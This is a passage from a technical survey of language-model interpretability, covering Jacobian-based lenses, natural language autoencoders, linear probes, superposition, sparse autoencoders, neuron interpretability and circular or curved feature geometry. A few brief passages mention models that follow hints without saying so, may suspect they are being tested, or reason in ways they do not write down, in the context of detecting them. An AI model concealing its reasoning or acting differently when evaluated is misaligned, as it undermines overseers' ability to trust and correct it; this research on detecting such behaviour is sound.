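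The lens in this test was fitted on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 hardly changed the result. In Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two at finding intermediates, so the small sample is probably not the whole explanation. The choice of model may matter more, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and leaves little for another lens to correct. Early positions also worsened the J-lens's results, perhaps because of massive activations. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved its typical rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, which was still far behind the logit lens.

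Most importantly, the test did not look for unspoken intermediate concepts, which the J-lens is mainly meant to find. Gurnee and colleagues had themselves found it the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The GPT-2 result is a good reason not to use the J-lens for such prediction, and not to assume that it helps in small models, but it doesn't contradict the swap experiments.

The same test showed that token rankings can be a misleading measure of a lens's quality. Both lenses add a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of the input, and in GPT-2 this amount correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A lens can therefore seem accurate because it favours common tokens. When the beginner kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens appeared to beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ever ranked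 first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Subtracting the fixed amount made both lenses look much worse without changing which was better. Tests that look for a specific word such as "Mars" are less affected by this problem, because a lens that lists only commas would fail them.

Results on larger open models are more encouraging. Nanda and two collaborators reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts. They also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" near the top of the readout after ambiguous sentences. Subtracting these tokens' vectors made the model worse at working out the context, although Nanda calls this result preliminary. Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per stream coordinate for each prompt. This is practical even for large models, and fitting one on four prompts for Qwen3.5-397B took about an hour on eight Nvidia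 H200 processors.

Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and predicts many false positives. A commenter on the review tested it on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The J-lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, while a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

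### Improving the early layers

In the first third of the layers, the stream might contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the J-lens might fail to read it. *R-lens* gives evidence for the second explanation. The R-lens changes how the derivatives pass backwards through the network, using three rules:

- It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant.
- It treats the nonlinear factor in an MLP's activation function as a constant.
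- It divides credit equally between the two factors of a gated neuron.

The last rule prevents double counting. If both factors are 3, their product is 9, but multiplying each factor by the product's derivative with respect to that factor gives 9 twice, or 18 in total. Halving both contributions brings the total back to 9.

In a sentence about Michael Jordan, the R-lens ranked "basketball" highly at layer 4, whereas the J-lens did so only at layer 20. For "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. The R-lens did not improve readouts in the smallest models, and it improved them most in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

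The J++ lens of October 2026 makes further corrections. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the J-lens average. They therefore group the stream vectors at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combine the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. It is still one matrix per layer, so it fits the formula at the start of this section. In their tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, though they ask readers to treat this as an early result. Like any linear map of this kind, it still produces only a list of tokens.

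### Natural language autoencoders

A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts are related. In May 2026, two months before the J-lens, another group at Anthropic introduced a method that describes a vector in sentences. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

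1. The verbaliser receives a stream vector in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one the vector came from, followed by a learned linear map.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original vector h and the reconstruction:

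loss = E[|h − AR(z)|²]

where z is the description and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. Before this stage, both models train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each vector. Without this preparation, the verbaliser produces nonsense. A further penalty during training helps to keep its descriptions readable.

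The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the variance of the original vectors. It was about 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and rose to 0.6–0.8 by the end. This is far more than the 10% in the J-space, but the two figures measure different things. A summary of the preceding text can help to reconstruct a vector even if it reveals little about what the model computed.

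Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also measured how informative the descriptions were. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training continued. For example, they revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation.

Editing a description can also change the model's output. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed vectors from both versions and added the difference between them to the stream. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the time, and some of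 the new lines were odd.

A fluent description can still be false. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name one of its kings whom the text never mentions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so this error has little effect on the reward if it barely changes the reconstructed vector. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could in principle add a conclusion that the original model never reached, much as the tuned lens produces an answer before the model has computed it.

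The general theme of a description was usually right even when the details were wrong, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Independent evidence is a better check than recurrence. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

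Descriptions are harder to check when they concern something nobody can observe directly, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test whether the descriptions varied as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

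## How many features fit in the stream

Lenses describe a stream vector with words from a fixed list, but a model may also represent features that no single word names, such as an open bracket or a sarcastic tone. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the stream. A stream of width 4,096 has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a large language model probably represents far more features than that.

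### Three claims about directions

The assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it combines three claims:

- **Reading.** The stream's component along some direction measures how strongly a feature is present.
- **Changing.** Moving the stream along some direction changes that feature in the model's output and leaves other features alone.
- **Adding.** When several features are present, the stream contains the sum of their vectors, each scaled by the feature's strength.

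In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch define the first two claims for the final vector, using pairs of words that differ in one concept. From the softmax formula,

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = (u_queen − u_king) · x

where x is the final vector after normalisation and u_t is the unembedding row of token t. Suppose the differences for "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man" and other such pairs all point along one direction. The component of x along it then measures how strongly the model favours female words. To change the concept, one needs a vector that shifts these odds when added to x but leaves the odds for unrelated concepts alone.

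The vector used to read a feature can differ from the vector added to change that feature alone. In a stream of width 2, let (1, 0) be the reading vector for gender (female against male words) and (1, 1) the reading vector for language (French against English). Adding (1, 0) to the stream raises both scores by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged.

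Park and colleagues also argue that the ordinary dot product may be the wrong way to compare such vectors. If we multiply the first coordinate of every final vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every unembedding row by 10, all logits stay the same, so we can't use the predictions to decide which version is right. But the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The paper instead proposes the product uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. This product is meant to make concepts that can vary independently perpendicular, and in Llama 2 7B most of the unrelated concepts tested were close to perpendicular under it.

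The objection has less force in the middle of the network. Normalisation there divides by the ordinary length of the stream, so stretching one coordinate would change what later sublayers compute. With RMSNorm, however, the learned scales can be moved into the neighbouring weights, and then rotating every stream vector and all the weight matrices to match gives the same model. Individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no special role in the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a non-privileged basis. MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

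The claim about adding has been challenged most directly. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different lengths. If length represented the intensity of a single feature, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also trained two vectors that produced different behaviours when added separately and an unrelated third behaviour when summed.

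One could object that ordinary text might never produce these vectors, since gradient descent was used to search for them. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined which vectors count as natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer models better than averages of activations do. Hewitt accepts that the experiments don't rule out many features behaving linearly, but they do mean that a successful change along a direction is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction for the feature. Some features, such as the days of the week, also seem to need several dimensions.

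### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe tests the claim about reading. Researchers collect stream vectors from texts with and without some property, then train a vector w and a number b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The model's own weights stay fixed.

A probe's success on its training examples means little, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions it can fit any labelling of 4,097 vectors, even a random one, unless the vectors lie in a smaller subspace. Testing on new texts solves this problem, but the probe may still have learned a property that merely accompanies the intended one, such as the presence of the word "terrible" instead of negative sentiment.

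A probe can also correctly detect details of the prompt that the stream retains but later layers never use. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a grammatical property such as tense never varied and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover it from the models' vectors.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A probe result is more convincing if the same probe does much worse on an untrained copy of the model. To show that the model uses the probed property, one has to change the stream and observe the output.

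### The arithmetic of superposition

Superposition avoids the limit of one feature per dimension by storing features in directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and high-dimensional spaces have a great many such directions. Suppose u is a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and v is a random one. If we rotate the space so that u becomes (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine between them is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. With d = 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

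Suppose the stream is the sum of 50 such vectors, one for each active feature, all with strength 1. A neuron that reads the direction of some inactive feature should get 0. Instead it gets the sum of 50 small cosines with random signs. Their variances add, so the typical size of the sum is

√50 / √4,096 ≈ 0.11

An active feature gives a reading of about 1, give or take the same 0.11. A neuron that fires only above 0.5 can tell the two cases apart almost every time. The table shows what happens as more features become active, if the model has a million others that are inactive:

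| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 156,000 |

This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. The number of available directions is much less of a constraint. The probability that two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine larger than ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so some arrangement keeps every pair's cosine below ε as long as N is less than e^(dε²/4). At a width of 4,096, that allows about 28,000 directions with cosines below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with cosines below 0.2.

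A network can compute with far fewer features than it can store. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved in 2024 that, for a broad class of problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features in superposition, which is far more than n but far fewer than the exponential number it could represent. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used the average squared overlap of 1/d to explain why wider models have lower loss. If interference between features causes most of the error, doubling the width should halve the loss from interference. They found roughly this relation in several families of language models.

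### When a small network chooses to share

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can actually produce superposition. Their toy model compresses n features into m dimensions with a matrix W, then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Without the ReLU, a model does best by keeping the m most important features and ignoring the rest. With the ReLU, a model trained on dense features does the same, but as the features become sparser, it stores more of them by using directions that aren't perpendicular.

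The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Let p be the probability that a feature is active. The model can store only the first feature and always output the average value of the second, which gives an expected error equal to the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. Alternatively, it can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. The ReLU then recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone, but the two partly cancel when both are active, which gives an expected error of p²/3. Sharing the dimension in this way gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7. The error is about 19 times smaller than with one stored feature at p = 0.05, and four times larger at p = 1.

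In the trained models, too, features switched abruptly between being ignored, sharing dimensions and having a dimension of their own. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into regular shapes. Some formed opposite pairs, with two features sharing one dimension, and others formed triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions. A feature active at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 at its two neighbours and −0.81 at the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the positive ones.

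Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly due to their setup, in which the features were independent and equally common. Making one feature more frequent pushed its neighbours away and distorted the pentagon. Features of real text vary widely in frequency and often occur together, so the toy model is stronger evidence that superposition is useful than that features in the stream form any particular arrangement.

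### Training a dictionary of features

If the stream is a sum of a few vectors from a large set, it should be possible to find the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, and the same method works on the stream:

1. Record the stream vector x at one layer for a very large number of tokens.
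2. Compute the activation of each dictionary feature, f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i). The dictionary usually has many times more features than the stream has dimensions.
3. Reconstruct the vector as x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1.
4. Adjust all of these weights to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activations, which keeps most of them at zero, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. The SAE learns its features without supervision, and researchers label each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

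Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors. A human rater scored neurons and features out of 14 for how well a hypothesis explained their behaviour. The median neuron scored 0, while the median feature scored 12. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle-layer stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to errors in computer code or to flattery.

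### What goes wrong with the dictionary

The penalty in the loss makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every active feature. If a feature's true strength is a and the SAE's estimate is f, the loss (a − f)² + λf is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Newer SAEs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of their total strength.

Other faults remain under both penalties, including one that researchers call absorption. Suppose one direction represents "starts with L" and a perpendicular one represents "lion", so that the word "lion" produces the sum of the two. Two separate dictionary features would each have activation 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum would have activation √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors including the first letter in the SAE's "lion" feature. The "starts with L" feature then does not activate on "lion",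 and anyone who relies on it will miss that word.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs, one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three more specific ones. Neither version is obviously correct. If every enlargement splits features further, we can't infer how many features the model has from the size of a dictionary.

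An SAE also leaves part of the stream unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the stream vector at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The exact figure is uncertain because it requires extrapolating a curve of loss against training computation. Published scores often make the damage look small by comparing it with the damage from deleting the whole vector, which is an easy standard to beat. The unexplained part could also contain the features an investigator is looking for.

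The labels can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues include SAEs among the methods that give plausible explanations of random networks. Text probably has sparse structure that a random network preserves, so a feature for French words may not reflect anything the model learned. SAEs, like probes, therefore need to be compared with results from untrained networks.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The SAE classifiers had no consistent advantage, even in conditions meant to favour them, such as scarce or mislabelled data. A probe is usually the better tool when the property is known in advance and labelled examples exist, while SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

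Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to decompose models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how the DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic over the previous year. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how they interact, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey attributes the change mostly to urgent needs, so it is not in itself evidence that decomposition is impossible.

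### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to apparently unrelated inputs. Several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a flaw in earlier comparisons, which had measured SAE features against the coordinates of the MLP's output. Those are coordinates of the stream, which has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones and set all others to their average values. Reproducing the model's preference this way took about a hundredth as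 many neurons as MLP output coordinates. With a better estimate of influence, which uses rules like those of the R-lens, about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, and the number of neurons needed was about the same as the number of SAE features.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in the small influential set are not hard to understand. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

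Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, in the 2014 image model InceptionV1, and now thinks it was misread. In one well-known example, a car feature spread into several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. When the model's architecture was improved but its size and training data stayed the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In this account, neurons that seem to mix concepts have usually grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

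The 90% figure depends on judgement. Weak activations are usually less tidy than strong ones, and someone has to decide whether two related uses count as one job. Goodfire's companion study has more objective tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks. They set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which another model then used to make predictions:

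| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate strong activations token by token | recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | exceeded the strongest activation in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because a vague description could be enough to beat random text. All three work best for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found account for most of the neurons' effect on later computation. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

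*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result on 23 open models, using the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is too many for a person to read a label for each one, however good the labels are. Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, its model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule.

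The choice of text matters too, because a description based on common text could fail in the unusual cases that safety researchers care about most. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would hold for nonsense, for malicious prompts, or for patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

### What neurons write

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a single effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, therefore used the J-lens to interpret the vectors that neurons write. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it added "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the apostle John. An automated description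 of the inputs that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because the J-lens can detect only concepts in its vocabulary and a neuron can still serve different purposes on different occasions. Facts were spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally added concepts related to the fact.

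Shone and Dunlap also tested whether different layers use the same directions for the same concepts. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If each layer used its own directions, the moved outputs should have lost their effect or changed their meaning. This result seems to conflict with the logit lens's failures in early and middle layers, but both can be true if the middle layers share a set of directions that the last layers translate into the directions the unembedding uses.

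Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' write vectors to the stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

There is still a good case for learned features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found detectors for curves at angles that no individual neuron covered, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* studied language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and reports that some features have dedicated neurons in the middle layers, while the early layers represent features with combinations of neurons in superposition. *Softmax Linear Units* reports a design that made more neurons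 understandable, but also signs that it made other features harder to see. Neurons also exist only in the MLPs, so describing what attention heads write, or the stream as a whole, requires directions from another source.

### Does a narrow stream have to mix features?

Whether neurons mix concepts and whether the stream uses superposition are separate questions. For example, a stream of width 2 can hold two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both coordinates respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this kind of rotation as one of three ways that units can respond to several features without superposition.

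Training can also favor neurons that mix concepts, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model predicts better when the neuron is ambiguous.

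Conversely, perfectly clean neurons would not guarantee a clean stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a stream of width 4,096. Put the dot products of all pairs of N unit vectors in a table. In d dimensions, this N × N matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to N. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared cosines, is therefore at least N²/d. Subtracting the N cosines of vectors with themselves and averaging over the remaining pairs gives

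average squared cosine ≥ (N/d − 1) / (N − 1)

For this model, the typical cosine between write vectors must be at least 0.0156. Random directions give almost exactly this value, so no arrangement can make it noticeably lower on average.

This requires superposition only if the neurons write many distinct features that later components need to tell apart. If a hundred neurons all add "John", they need only one direction. The Gemma 3 result suggests that such sharing, or something similar, is common. The largest Gemma 3 model has a width of 5,376. If the 286,000 neurons needed for one token each wrote a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the typical interference at the end would be √(286,000 / 5,376), or about 7.3, and no feature of strength 1 would be readable. Real writes must therefore differ greatly in strength, share directions or cancel one another, as most contributions did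 in Oskin's model. A neuron with a clear label may supply only a small part of a feature in the stream.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, because the stream has a much greater need for compression and superposition in both places would produce too much noise. Linsefors also cites a method for breaking a model's weights into simpler parts, which yields fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. On this view, Goodfire's results would be compatible with the arithmetic of the narrow stream.

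Interference in the stream would complicate the analysis of a model even if every neuron or feature were perfectly labeled. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that two unrelated features can have a large virtual weight between them just because their directions overlap. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. To identify such weights more directly, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each virtual weight by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the predictions.

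## Features that are curves and shapes

A single direction works well for a property that a text can have more or less of, such as being in French, but less well for the day of the week. If a model placed the seven days at equal steps along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends even though they are consecutive days. If it gave each day its own perpendicular direction, it would use seven dimensions, and Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Friday. A circle needs only two dimensions and places each day between the days before and after it.

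A feature is not truly two-dimensional just because it has two coordinates. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
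- The parts are never active together, as with one direction for each breed of dog.

A circle meets neither condition. If the first coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates depend on each other, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. Real data never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely each feature fits them.

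### Circles for days and months

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tends to represent a two-dimensional feature with many similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity and reconstructed the stream from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century formed circles in the correct order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

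To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then trained a linear map from the stream at the day's token to the point (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)), where n is the day's number. They moved the stream to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did.

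They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the angle largely determined which day the model gave. The circle also represents times between the days, with "very early on Monday" lying closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did.

These results suggest that the model adds two days by rotating the circle by 2/7 of a turn, or about 103 degrees. But the intervention changed only the starting day, and any method of addition that reads the starting day from the circle would give the same results. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems about days.

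In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the rotation idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model does ordinary addition instead. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The MLP in layer 18 combines the two inputs at the last position, but a circular representation of the resulting month appears there only in layers 22 to 25.

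Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by exchanging small subspaces of the stream between prompts. When they inserted the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Conversely, inserting the sum from a months question into an addition prompt produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, a difference that rotation around a 12-month circle would have erased because both sums correspond to March.

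Llama does the addition using circles for numbers instead of the calendar circles. The number circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so 14 lies four tenths of the way around the circle with period 10 and four fifths of the way around the one with period 5. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The study tested one model, and only on questions that count forwards, so other models may well use the calendar circles differently.

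### Counting characters on a line

Much of the text models learn from, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model has to know how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. It receives none of these numbers directly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. In their main example, the lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42, so "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not.

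Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 stream vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because one number, the count, specifies a position on it. A linear probe also predicts the count very well from the stream after layer 1 (R² = 0.985), but this accuracy doesn't show that the count lies along a single direction.

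Two interventions showed that the model uses this subspace. Setting the residual stream's component in the subspace to zero raised the loss sharply when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count, in only the six dimensions of the subspace. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

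Attention heads build the curve together. Each important head in the first layer writes almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are summed in the residual stream. The outputs of five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and those of eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Why the curve bends

A model can't make its vectors arbitrarily long, so 150 counts placed along a straight line have to be close together. In the table, no vector is longer than 1. The table compares three ways of spacing the counts evenly and shows how far off the estimated count would be if noise moved the vector by 0.05 along the line or curve.

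| Shape | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts | Error from noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 | 3.7 counts |
| 300-degree arc of a circle | 2 | 0.035 | 1.4 counts |
| Winding curve | 6 | 0.193 | 0.3 counts |

The winding curve in this example is

(cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t, cos 9t, sin 9t) / √3

with t running from 0 to 300 degrees. Every point on it has length 1, yet neighbouring counts are about 14 times as far apart as on the straight line.

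The disadvantage of this curve is that distant counts can become similar again. The cosine similarity between two counts is 0.14 when they are 10 apart but 0.42 when they are 20 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound in Claude, and showed that it arises whenever many points are packed into a few dimensions while neighbours stay close. The real curve is less precise than the one in the table. Probes trained to identify the exact count after layer 1 were typically off by about 5 characters.

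Bending also lets an attention head compare two counts. If the current count i and the line width k each lay along a single direction, the attention score would be proportional to i × k. A count of 45 would then score twice as high on a 100-character line as on a 50-character line, even though the longer line still has 55 characters left. Now put both numbers on a circle at 2 degrees per character, and let the head rotate the current count by 10 degrees. The score becomes

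cos(2(k − i) − 10)

with the angle in degrees, and it is highest when exactly 5 characters remain, whatever the width.

Claude's attention heads do something very similar. In the stream, the vectors for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices raise this to nearly 1, and the best match is between a count and a slightly larger width. That head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates the values. The vectors for characters remaining form a curve that lies mostly in two dimensions.

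In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This lets a single flat boundary separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake by the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line length drew the heads' attention away from the earlier line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

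### Distance along the curve

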